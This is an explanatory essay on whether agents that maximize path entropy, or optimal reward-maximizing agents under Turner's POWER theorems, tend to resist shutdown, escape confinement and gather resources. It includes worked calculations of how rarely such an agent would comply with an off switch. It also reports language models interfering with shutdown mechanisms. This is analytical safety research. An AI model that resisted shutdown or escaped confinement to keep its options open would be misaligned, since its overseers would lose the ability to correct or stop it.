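# Whether maximizing future path entropy implies shutdown avoidance and power-seeking

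## What path entropy is and what it means for an agent to maximize it

Path entropy measures how many different futures are open from a given state and how evenly probability spreads over them. Researchers in physics and neuroscience have proposed it as an agent's entire objective. An agent with only this objective, called a path-entropy maximizer, acts to keep as many different futures open as possible.

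A machine that is switched off has only one future, in which it stays off. Critics of path entropy maximization, and some of its proponents, therefore infer that a machine told only to keep its futures diverse would try to prevent its own shutdown. By the same reasoning, it would gather resources and escape any enclosure, since both keep paths open. The strength of this inference depends on what counts as a path and what sort of motion the count assumes, and the two leading definitions of path entropy assume different sorts of motion.

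### Counting paths

Take a machine on a large tiled floor that can step north, south, east or west. Over three steps it has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible paths. If it picks every move with equal probability, each path has probability 1/64. The entropy of a set of paths with probabilities $p$ is

$$H = -\sum p \ln p ,$$

which here comes to ln 64, or 3 ln 4, about 4.16 nats (the nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is the natural one).

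Path entropy depends on how likely each path is, as well as on the number of paths. Suppose the same machine goes north 97% of the time and in each other direction 1% of the time. All 64 paths remain possible, but the entropy drops to about 0.50 nats, less than two equally likely paths would give. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026), a review of such theories, describes maximizing path entropy as roughly maximizing the logarithm of the number of paths. That is right if paths the machine rarely takes count for little.

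Entropy also adds up along a path, so each free choice among four moves contributes another ln 4. All the entropy so far is action entropy, which comes from the machine's own choices. Path entropy also includes state entropy, which comes from unpredictable outcomes. For example, if the floor is slippery and the machine has a 50% chance of sliding one tile further after any move, each step contributes a further ln 2 of state entropy.

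### Causal path entropy

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, a short physics paper, began from a familiar effect. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have far more tangled arrangements open to them than straight ones. Physicists call such a pull an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced arrangements at one moment with whole histories: they took all the paths of a fixed duration $\tau$ that start from the present state, and defined the causal path entropy of that state as

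$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B \int \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0)) \,\ln \Pr(x(t)\,|\,x(0)) \; \mathcal{D}x(t) .$$

This is the formula for the tiled floor again, in continuous form. $X$ labels the present state $x(0)$, $x(t)$ is a path leading out of it, and Pr is the probability of that path given the starting point, with everything the surroundings might do in the meantime averaged in. The integral runs over all such paths, and Boltzmann's constant $k_B$ puts the result into physical units. The force is then

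$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c \,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\,\big|_{X_0} .$$

The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which path entropy rises fastest from the present state $X_0$, and how steeply it rises. The causal path temperature $T_c$ sets the strength of the force in that direction relative to any other forces on the system. The horizon $\tau$ sets how far ahead the paths run, and events after it have no influence. Wissner-Gross (2013) shortened the formula to F = T∇S<sub>τ</sub> in *A new equation for intelligence*, a talk for a general audience, and presented it as an equation for intelligence.

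In the simulations, a heat bath jostles the parts of the system that the force acts on. To calculate the force, the simulations run the system forward many times from its present state, starting each run with a random kick. The force is the average of these first kicks, with more weight given to those that open up more diverse long-term paths. Its size depends on the ratio of $T_c$ to the temperature of the bath. *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour* (2017), inspired by *Causal Entropic Forces*, applies the same method to groups of moving agents, sampling hypothetical trajectories from each agent's current position.

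The best-known example is a cart with a hinged pole that starts out hanging straight down. The force acts only on the cart. In Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulation, the cart swung the pole up and kept it upright, although upright was not specified as a target. They explain that moving the pole from the top to any other angle takes little energy, so more futures are reachable from there than from the bottom. Spinning the pole continuously would also take it through every angle, but only in one direction, which would exclude paths that rotate the other way. The pole affects how the cart moves because path entropy is measured over the whole system, including the parts that the force does not act on directly.

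Both parameters have to be large enough. Wissner-Gross and Freer report that interesting behavior appeared when the energy $k_B T_c$ exceeded the energy needed to lift the pole, and when $\tau$ exceeded the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity. That makes sense: a weak push cannot pay for the climb, and a short horizon closes before the benefits of being at the top show up. (The force vanishes altogether under some conditions, and Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that the pole-balancing example meets one of them.)

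### The maximum occupancy principle

A group at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona reached a similar idea by studying animal behavior. Animals move about and play even when they have nothing obvious to gain. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose that moving about is itself the goal, and that food and safety are means to more of it. They call this the maximum occupancy principle.

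Their model is a Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that chooses step by step. In state $s$ the agent takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$, and the world then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. The rule $\pi$ is the agent's policy. The value of a state under a policy is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[h_0 + \gamma h_1 + \gamma^2 h_2 + \cdots\right] , \qquad h_t = \alpha\, H(A|s_t) + \beta\, H(S'|s_t,a_t) ,$$

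and the agent adopts the policy that makes this as large as possible from every state. $H(A|s_t)$ is the action entropy at step $t$, the spread of the agent's own choices. $H(S'|s_t,a_t)$ is the state entropy, the spread of what the world does in response. Their weighted sum $h_t$ is the agent's score for that step, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen on the way from $s$.

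The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, limits how far ahead the agent looks, as the horizon does in the 2013 definition, but it does so by gradually reducing the weight of later steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent effectively looks about a hundred steps ahead. If $\alpha$ is 1 and a machine has four free moves at every step forever, its value is ln 4 / (1 − 0.99), or about 139 nats.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each kind of variety counts, and only their ratio affects what the agent does. In most of their experiments, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, so only the variety of the agent's own actions counted. In a world without chance, $\beta$ makes no difference because state entropy is zero. Where there is chance, it can matter a lot. In one experiment with four rooms, every action in one of the rooms moved the agent to a random neighboring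 position. The larger $\beta$ was, the more time the agent spent in that room. A larger $\gamma$ reduced that time, since an agent can't reliably reach food if it can't control where it moves.

The best policy has a neat form. Fix a state, and write $q(a)$ for what action $a$ brings apart from its contribution to action entropy: $\beta$ times the state entropy it causes, plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the state it leads to. The agent must choose probabilities that trade a high average $q$ against a wide spread of actions. The solution makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(q(a)/\alpha)$, and putting those probabilities back into the objective gives the value equation

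$$V(s) = \alpha \ln \sum_a \exp\left[\frac{\beta\, H(S'|s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,V(s')}{\alpha}\right] .$$

$V$ appears on both sides, so one solves the equation by guessing values and updating them until they stop changing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the equation's unique solution.

In the earlier example of three steps on the tiled floor, with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and no discounting, suppose one of the four first moves leads into a narrow passage where only one move is possible at each of the two remaining steps. The three ordinary moves each lead to 16 further paths and the passage leads to one, which makes 49 paths in all. The equation gives ln(16 + 16 + 16 + 1) = ln 49, about 3.89 nats. The best policy makes all 49 paths equally likely, so the agent enters the passage with probability 1/49. The probability of each first move is proportional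 to the number of paths that follow it, so the agent would favor the passage if it led to a large hall with many more paths than the other moves offer.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues justify using entropy, rather than another measure of variety, by placing four conditions on the gain from a transition. The gain must depend only on the transition's probability, be larger for rarer transitions, vary smoothly with probability, and add up over successive steps to the gain of the path. They prove that only the negative logarithm of the probability, up to a constant factor, meets these conditions, and its average is the entropy. Additivity is the main reason the gain must be logarithmic, and it also makes a step-by-step value equation possible.

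A relative entropy objective looks almost the same but behaves very differently. It scores the agent's choices by how far they depart from a default policy. If the default is to pick evenly among the available actions, the score at each step is the action entropy minus the logarithm of the number of available actions. The best possible score is then zero whether the agent has four actions or four hundred, so it is no longer drawn to states that offer more choice. That attraction depends on rewarding the absolute amount of variety. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reject the relative version as self-defeating for their purposes.

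*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends the principle to agents that cannot observe everything by treating the agent's beliefs about hidden facts as part of its state. The value equation has the same form, with $\alpha$ fixed at 1.

### Random futures and chosen futures

The two definitions have much in common, but they differ in which future paths they count. Causal path entropy, as Wissner-Gross and Freer compute it, scores a state by the paths that random motion would take from it. Those paths include the effects of friction, random kicks and the system's ordinary internal forces, but not the causal entropic force itself, so in effect the agent rates its position as if it were about to stop steering. The maximum occupancy principle scores a state by the paths the best policy would take from it, so the agent assumes it will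 act optimally from then on.

The two can differ greatly. For example, a machine might be in a cell where it has four possible moves at every step. The way out takes ten exact moves in a row, and any mistake sends the machine back to the start. Beyond it is a hall with eight possible moves at every step. Random motion gets through on about one attempt in a million (4<sup>10</sup> is 1,048,576), so over any modest horizon the hall adds almost nothing to the cell's causal path entropy. A planner can leave deliberately, giving up 10 ln 4 nats over the ten fixed moves and then gaining an extra ln 2 nats at every step in the hall. With little discounting, it makes up the loss after twenty steps in the hall.

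The 2013 force and the maximum occupancy principle also differ in what the agent does once it reaches a state with many possible futures. The 2013 force drives the cart and pole toward the position with the greatest variety of possible futures and holds it there, whether or not any of those futures occurs. Under the maximum occupancy principle, the agent gets credit only for variety that it goes on to produce. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave their agent a cart and pole, ending the run if the pole tipped more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the end of its track, the pole swung constantly from side to side through a wide range of angles, which they describe as dancing.

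Readers often confuse empowerment with path entropy and state entropy. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) defines it as the most information an agent's actions could carry to its later sensor readings. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) expresses this quantity as the variety of outcomes minus the variety that remains once the actions are known. Empowerment therefore measures control, and noise adds nothing to it. A room where every action has a random result has no value to an empowerment maximizer, but it can attract an agent that values state entropy. Maximizing empowerment often favors the same behavior as maximizing path entropy, such as keeping the pole upright, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

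### Shutdown, confinement, resources, power and corrigibility

In the dispute about off switches, shutdown means any act by which an operator ends the agent's ability to act. The usual model is an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where "stay" is the only action. Such a state has a value of exactly zero under the maximum occupancy principle, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the objective gives the agent a survival instinct. The model treats shutdown as death, although people can switch a machine back on.

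Confinement means limits that operators place on the states an agent can reach, such as a locked room, a simulated world or a computer with no network connection. A confined agent can still have an enormous number of paths available. Resource acquisition means gaining energy, money, materials or computing capacity that widens the agent's later choices or lets it keep choosing for longer. An agent can do this without depriving anyone, or by taking what others need.

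Power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and power-seeking is acting to gain or keep that ability. Neither term implies malice or an effect on other people. Storing food for the winter and seizing a power station both count as power-seeking under this definition, which is one reason people can move from a mild conclusion about power-seeking to an alarming one without noticing.

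Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept shutdown and correction without resisting, manipulating its operators or disabling the means of correction. A machine may never resist shutdown and still not be corrigible, if it is too weak to resist or does not yet understand what the off switch does.

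## The case that resisting shutdown is built into the objective

The idea that a path-entropy maximizer would try to escape confinement comes from Wissner-Gross, one of the two people who defined causal path entropy. In 2013, the science and science-fiction website io9 interviewed Wissner-Gross for the article *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* and raised the problem of boxing, which means keeping a powerful AI inside a sealed system. Wissner-Gross answered that the theory predicts AIs "may be fundamentally antithetical to being boxed". If intelligence arises when a system maximizes its causal path entropy, then a tendency to escape boxes is part of what produces the intelligence. Wissner-Gross also suggested redefining general AI as the physical effect of a process that tries to avoid being boxed.

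Wissner-Gross told io9 that intelligence may grow out of the effort to control as many possible futures as possible. This reverses the usual story, in which people build a very intelligent machine and it then decides to take over the world. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), a news report from the day the physics paper came out, describes the same reversal, as does the 2013 talk that presented F = T∇S<sub>τ</sub> as an equation for intelligence. In the talk's transcript on the subtitling site Amara, Wissner-Gross says that "intelligence doesn't like to get trapped".

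The claim that every kind of intelligence depends on maximizing path entropy goes well beyond the simulations, which show only that it is one way to produce behavior that looks intelligent, such as balancing a pole. But the argument about off switches doesn't need that claim, because it concerns only machines built to maximize path entropy.

In the interview, Wissner-Gross also thought it conceivable that an AI able to rewrite its own program would settle on causal entropy maximization and keep getting better at it, which would make the objective harder to remove later. Wissner-Gross had no general answer when asked whether such an AI would be friendly. The evidence of escape in the interview is a simulated pogo stick that found a way to break its own simulation.

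Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about survival, though they did not discuss AI containment. The survival instinct they describe arises only because absorbing states have zero value, not because staying alive has value of its own. For the same reason, their agent will avoid a room with many available actions if too many of those actions lead to absorbing states.

### The argument in four premises

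Together these claims make an argument with four premises:

1. Shutdown ends the agent's paths.
2. Resources open further paths.
3. Confinement removes paths.
4. The agent prefers more path entropy to less.

If all four hold, the agent will avoid shutdown, gather resources and leave confinement whenever it can do so without giving up more paths than it gains.

The agent's preference for more path entropy is true by definition, since an agent without it isn't a path-entropy maximizer. (Whether a particular training method really produces such an agent is a separate question.)

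In the models, shutdown ends paths by definition. The modeler makes shutdown an absorbing state and counts only what the agent does, so shutdown has a value of zero. For an actual machine, it is an empirical claim that shutdown ends paths, and a doubtful one if the operators usually switch the machine back on. Some other ways of scoring shutdown also give it a value above zero.

The premise about confinement is partly a theorem. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that removing available actions can never raise the value of any state, so a limit that only takes options away never makes a path-entropy maximizer better off. How much worse off it makes the agent depends on what lies outside the limit, which is an empirical matter. In one of their simulations, Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the causal entropic force to a particle in a two-dimensional box. The force pushed the particle to the center,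 the position farthest from the walls, where random motion has the most diverse paths ahead of it. The particle couldn't pass through the walls, so the simulation doesn't test whether it would have left, but it does show that limits affect the motion of such a system even before it touches them.

Whether a resource opens more paths is an empirical question. Energy clearly does when the agent runs on a limited store, and tools can too. Wissner-Gross and Freer built a puzzle in which a large disc, driven by the causal entropic force, could not fit into a tube that held a small disc. The large disc knocked a second small disc into the tube, which freed the first, and the large disc could then push that one around too. The talk on Amara extends the idea to money, with an investor who gives up ready cash now to have more wealth, and so more options, later. An agent that reasons this way will accept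 having fewer options for a while if enough open up afterward. These examples don't show that more of a resource is always better, and a resource can stop adding paths once the agent has plenty of it.

The argument also depends on a rarely stated premise that the agent's model of the world includes the off switch and that the agent can affect the chance of shutdown. A machine that doesn't know about its operators won't resist them, whatever its objective. Wissner-Gross and Freer similarly suggest that causal entropic forces might give an agent a survival advantage, but only to the extent that its strength and its ability to anticipate the future allow.

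### An off switch in the value equation

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues never give their agent an off switch, but we can work out from their value equation what the agent would do with one. The illustrative calculation below, which does not appear in their work, sets α = 1 and β = 0, so only action entropy counts.

Suppose the machine is in a room where it has $n$ moves at every step, forever. The room is then worth $\ln n/(1-\gamma)$, and being off is worth 0.

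Now an operator reaches for the switch. The machine chooses once between complying, which turns it off for good, and resisting, which returns it to the room for good. Either result comes one step later, so the machine discounts it by γ. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its discounted value. For complying this is $e^0 = 1$. For resisting it is $\exp[\gamma \ln n/(1-\gamma)]$, which is the same as $n^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$. The probability of complying is therefore

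$$P(\text{comply}) = \frac{1}{1 + n^{\gamma/(1-\gamma)}} .$$

With four moves and γ = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the machine complies 20% of the time. At γ = 0.9, the exponent is 9 and the probability of compliance drops to 1 in 262,145. At γ = 0.99, the exponent is 99 and the probability is about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>59</sup>.

Foresight (γ) affects compliance far more than the number of moves available in the room. Doubling the moves from four to eight at γ = 0.9 makes compliance about 500 times rarer, but raising γ to 0.99 has a much larger effect. In a room with only one move, the formula correctly predicts that the machine complies half the time, because a room with no choices is worth no more than being off.

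The example so far assumes that resistance always works and costs nothing. Both assumptions are easy to relax. If resistance succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise ends in shutdown anyway, the value of resisting falls to a tenth. If it always succeeds but first takes the machine through ten steps with no choice of action, the room's value arrives ten steps later and shrinks by γ<sup>10</sup>. With four moves in the room, the chance of compliance becomes:

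| Discount factor | Resistance always works | Works one time in ten | Works after ten forced steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 20% | 47% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 4 in a million | 22% | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 1 in 4 × 10<sup>59</sup> | 1 in 900,000 | 1 in 8 × 10<sup>53</sup> |

At γ = 0.9, poor odds of success make a large difference, and the machine complies more than a fifth of the time. At γ = 0.99 it almost always resists, even though nine attempts in ten fail. It loses nothing by trying, since a failed attempt leads to the same shutdown as compliance. This would change if operators could impose an outcome with a lower value than shutdown, but with α = 1 and β = 0 no outcome has a value below zero, the value of shutdown.

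The policy gives every available action some probability, however small, because exponentials are always positive. Compliance therefore keeps a nonzero probability because it is an available action, not because the policy defers to the operator. Having that option adds only about four millionths of a nat of path entropy at γ = 0.9.

The small chance of pressing the switch can add up if the switch is always within reach. Suppose the machine can choose at every step between its four ordinary moves and a fifth action that turns it off. Solving the value equation at γ = 0.5 gives about a 5.6% chance per step of shutdown, so the machine lasts 18 steps on average. At γ = 0.9 it lasts about a million. A very short-sighted path-entropy maximizer would therefore soon switch itself off without being asked, and only one that looks far enough ahead would tend to avoid shutdown.

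### Survival without a reward for surviving

Simulations support the first half of this argument, that agents whose only objective is path entropy keep themselves alive. In the main experiment, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built a grid world of four rooms, each five squares by five, with small openings between neighboring rooms and a food source in the far corner of each. The agent could stay put or step in any of eight directions not blocked by a wall. It could store at most 100 units of energy and lost one unit per step. At zero energy it entered an absorbing state. The discount factor was 0.99, and the objective included only action entropy.

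They compared this agent with two others. A random walker picked evenly among the available moves. A reward seeker got one point for each step it stayed alive, plus a tiny bonus for reaching food, and took a random move 45% of the time so that its behavior would also vary. In episodes of 50,000 steps, where each step at a food source restored 10 units of energy, the path-entropy maximizer went into all four rooms. It visited every square of the world across a range of food values, except when the food gave very little energy. The reward seeker spent most of its time around one food source. The random walker starved before it had visited much of the world.

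The two agents that survived lived about equally long because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues chose the reward seeker's 45% to match the lifespans, so the comparison with the random walker is more useful here. The random walker always has as much action entropy as its position allows, and it dies because it never gives up variety now to have more later. The path-entropy maximizer does make that trade. With only five units of energy left, it headed for food with little or no variation, and near the corners its policy narrowed to a single action. An agent with a relative entropy objective, which has no preference between living states and absorbing ones, died very quickly in the same rooms.

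The result also holds for an agent that has to learn how its world works. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a standard learning algorithm and set all its rewards to zero. An episode ended in an absorbing state if the robot's body dropped too low or rose too high. The robot learned to steady itself and walk around, sometimes jumping or spinning. When they added a limited energy store and a source of food, the robot went directly to the food, then wandered off.

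A test with a predator is closer to the situation of a machine and its operator, because something else in the world can end the agent's paths. The agent was a "mouse" in a small arena with a "cat", one food source, an obstacle in the middle, and a home the cat could not enter. The cat tended to move toward the mouse and killed it on contact. The mouse often drew the cat into a chase around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled in both directions about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive went clockwise in about 90% of its circuits. The entropy-maximizing mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy and risked getting caught when it was close to starving.

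So a path-entropy maximizer can exploit the behavior of whatever threatens it in more than one way. If it could do the same to its operators, its evasions would be hard to predict. But the mouse started with an exact description of how the cat moves, including the odds of each step, and no machine has such a description of the people around it.

In September 2026, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tested whether the behavior persists when the agent is unsure where food is. The agent moved on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. At each step, a full source had a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one had a 20% chance of refilling, and the agent could check a source only by going to it. The agent could store up to 30 units of energy, and each meal gave 15. Above about 15 units, it moved in varied ways and often switched between the two sources. Below that level, it went for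 food much more directly.

They compared the path-entropy maximizer with an agent based on active inference, a theory in which agents act to reach outcomes they prefer and to reduce their uncertainty. The active inference agent had an explicit preference against running out of energy and a setting for how random its choices were. At the setting where the two agents had similarly varied choices and comparable lifespans, the path-entropy maximizer traveled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. With less randomness, the active inference agent lived longer but settled at one source. A path-entropy maximizer therefore accepts some danger for the sake of variety, which people who speak of a survival instinct can easily miss.

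There is less evidence on resources. The most developed evidence comes from a related objective, empowerment, which measures control over later outcomes. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained empowerment-maximizing agents in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, without any reward from the game. After a billion training steps, the agents reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method driven by exploration alone. They collected wood and saplings, made tools, and dodged or killed zombies. Early in training, some built a shelter out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

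Ji and colleagues explain the survival behavior by saying that a dead agent has no control and therefore no empowerment, which is nearly the wording path entropy theorists use. The resource gathering is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ji and colleagues defined empowerment over the contents of the agent's inventory, and an agent that has to control what is in its inventory will naturally fill it. They left out health and hunger so that the agent would not learn skills such as lowering its own health. The result would also need to be repeated with path entropy.

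### Where the survival instinct comes from

In all the path-entropy experiments, the modelers assigned death a value of zero. Kiefer argues that this choice makes the agents avoid death. Physically, death is nearly the opposite of a zero-entropy state. The boundary between the organism and its surroundings breaks down, its parts scatter, and the whole system ends up with more entropy than before. If the agent valued only entropy, death ought to attract it.

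Kiefer concludes that the survival instinct is an implicit constraint on the maximization of entropy. The constraint enters when a modeler divides the world into an agent with a set of actions and an environment with states. After that division, an agent's losing all its actions counts as a loss, whatever happens to the atoms. Active inference includes a similar constraint explicitly, as a preference for the conditions that keep the agent going. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept the comparison. They write that an analogous mechanism arises implicitly in their theory from the treatment of terminal states, and their program sets the value of every zero-energy state to zero.

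The objection is less damaging for an agent with β = 0, which isn't rewarded for disorder in its surroundings. Such an agent has no reason to favor decay, because decay isn't one of its actions. Kiefer could fairly reply that counting only the agent's own actions relies on the kind of division at issue. The objection also fits organisms better than machines, because a switched-off machine stays intact.

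Kiefer's argument does change the sense in which resistance to shutdown is "built in", because entropy alone doesn't produce it. A designer who uses the maximum occupancy principle in its usual form adds it by giving the agent a set of actions and treating their loss as permanent and worthless. The designer could change these choices, but they are enough for the critics' case, since every agent that could die in the path-entropy experiments of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues was designed this way.

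### Starvation is not an off switch

The agents in these experiments died by starving, falling over, or running into a predator, never because an operator shut them down. An agent can observe its energy falling, predict that reaching zero is permanent, and always delay starvation by eating, without acting against anyone. An operator, by contrast, decides when to use an off switch, perhaps in response to what the machine does, and may turn the machine on again the next day. To avoid shutdown, the machine might have to disable the switch or mislead the operator, though the easiest way might be to give the operator no reason to use the switch.

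The value equation does not distinguish between these cases as long as they end in the same absorbing state, which is why the calculated values of staying on and being switched off differ so much. It would take experiments to find out whether an agent that had to learn about operators and switches from experience would act on that difference. No published experiment seems to have given a path-entropy maximizer an off switch under someone else's control.

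Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on language models. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), they placed tool-using models in environments with an explicit shutdown mechanism, and some of the models interfered with it while trying to complete an unfinished task. Because the models had a task to finish, their behavior is evidence about agents with ordinary goals, for which staying on is a means to achieve them.

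## The case from instrumental convergence, and how the two arguments differ

An agent with a task to finish has a reason to stay switched on even if it places no value on survival or variety. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals will still tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any goal. He called these tendencies drives and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

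*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals (things they want for their own sake) will pursue similar intermediate goals. Bostrom combined it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, we can't work out a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but we can still guess that it will want to keep running.

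The instrumental convergence argument does not involve path entropy, but it leads to much the same predictions about behavior. Whether support for one argument also supports the other depends on exactly what the theorems behind instrumental convergence prove.

### Measuring power by averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the thesis into theorems about Markov decision processes. In their setting a goal is a reward function $R$, which gives every state a number, and the agent collects as much discounted reward as it can. Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the most reward it can expect from state $s$ onward. Someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can average this over many possible goals, and that average, suitably adjusted, is the POWER of the state:

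$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right] .$$

$\mathcal D$ is the probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front converts a total into a weighted average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

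Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that offers no choice has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can go to either of two states and stay there, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With $n$ such states, POWER is $n/(n+1)$. An action is called power-seeking if it leads on average to states with more POWER than some alternative does.

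### What "most goals" means

POWER depends heavily on the distribution over reward functions. If the only rewarded state is shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most reward functions" that doesn't rely on one chosen distribution.

Turner and colleagues solve this problem by taking any reward function and reassigning its values to the states in every possible way. The resulting set of functions is called the original function's orbit. A claim such as "A is better than B" holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, A is better than B under at least as many functions as B is better than A. They compare this to a vote, and apply the same procedure to distributions of reward functions.

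Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost catches Pac-Man, Pac-Man reaches a cherry, or Pac-Man reaches an apple. The endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Only two of the six possible orders assign the 10 to the ghost. In the other four, the highest-valued ending requires Pac-Man to survive. Any three different numbers would give the same count, so the conclusion depends only on the fact that two of the three endings require survival.

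This count of possibilities is not the probability that an actual machine has such a goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some members of an orbit may be much more likely than others in practice.

### The theorems and their conditions

One theorem compares the POWER of two states, A and B. An option here is a record of how much discounted time a policy spends in each state, and an option is worthwhile if some reward function makes it strictly better than every other. Suppose that swapping certain states for others turns B's worthwhile options into a subset of A's options. Then A has at least as much POWER as B for most distributions of bounded rewards, whatever the discount factor. If A also has a worthwhile option outside that subset, then it is not true that B has at least as much POWER as A for most of these distributions.

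A companion theorem compares actions, and it is the one that supports the idea that agents keep their options open. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, the first action tends to lead to more POWER and also tends to be optimal. The claim about POWER requires that the agent be unable to return to its starting point after taking the second action. The claim about optimality requires that the agent be able to reach the states behind the two actions only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) at the start. Without some condition of this sort, an agent might take the action that leads to fewer options and still reach the other options later, losing nothing.

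Exact copies are rare outside toy examples, and Turner and colleagues call the required symmetries hard to satisfy. They prove a more widely applicable theorem for agents that care only about average reward in the long run (γ = 1). For such an agent, rewards along the way don't matter, only the states or cycles of states where it ends up. Under the theorem, these agents tend to end up in larger sets of final states and cycles rather than smaller ones, provided that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller and that neither shares any states with the remaining possibilities.

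An average-reward agent therefore tends not to remain forever in a given state if it could remain in others. It may still visit that state, just as a robot that tends not to idle forever at the center of a room may cross the center many times. But shutdown is an absorbing state, which an agent can't leave once it enters, so for most reward functions the best long-run policy avoids shutdown entirely.

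The argument depends heavily on whether shutdown is permanent. Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states lead to each other with certainty in a single step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. If operators always switched a machine back on at the next step, being off would lower its POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) connects the theorems directly to off switches, arguing that most goals conflict with ours, so an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. That goes further than the proofs, which cover optimal behavior in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and the philosophers Thorstad and Gallow dispute that the reasoning supports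 such a conclusion.

### One graph, measured both ways

Turner and colleagues' main example is small enough to compare with path entropy by hand. The agent starts at a junction with three exits, one leading to shutdown and the other two to separate rooms with two places each. In the left room, the agent can stay in the first place or step to the second, but from the second it must step straight back. In the right room, it can stay in either place or move between them.

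With uniform random rewards, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2 and the first place in the right room has a POWER of 2/3. The first place in the left room has a POWER between these, (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). It is below 2/3 because, when the second place in that room has the better reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

The paper doesn't calculate path entropy, so the calculation here is separate. If each distinct move counts as one action, the number of paths in the right room doubles at every step, which adds ln 2 to the path entropy. In the left room, the number of paths follows the Fibonacci sequence (2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), which in the long run grows by a factor of 1.618 per step and so adds ln 1.618. After ten steps, there are 1,024 paths in the right room, 144 in the left room, and one in shutdown.

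| State | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 | Long-run path entropy per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Left room | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Right room | 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

POWER and path entropy rank the two rooms the same way, even for short-sighted agents. As γ falls to zero, the left room's POWER rises to 2/3, equal to the right room's, and a path-entropy maximizer that looks only one step ahead also values both rooms at ln 2.

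But the two arguments reach the same conclusion for different reasons. Turner and colleagues discard the option of alternating between the two places in the right room, because no reward function makes alternating strictly better than settling in whichever place has more reward. That leaves an ordinary agent with two options worth considering in the right room, staying in one place or staying in the other. For a path-entropy maximizer, staying in one place for ten steps is only one of 1,024 paths, and nearly all the room's value comes from paths that move between the places, which give an ordinary agent no advantage.

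Shutdown also scores much higher under POWER, with three quarters of the right room's POWER but none of its path entropy. POWER is an average over goals, and shutdown serves some goals best. With uniform random rewards and an agent that cares only about the long run, shutdown is the best available ending for about 24% of reward functions in this graph. With γ = 0.9 and only action entropy counted, a path-entropy maximizer at the same junction would enter shutdown about once in 600 times, and less often with a higher γ.

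### Where the measures disagree

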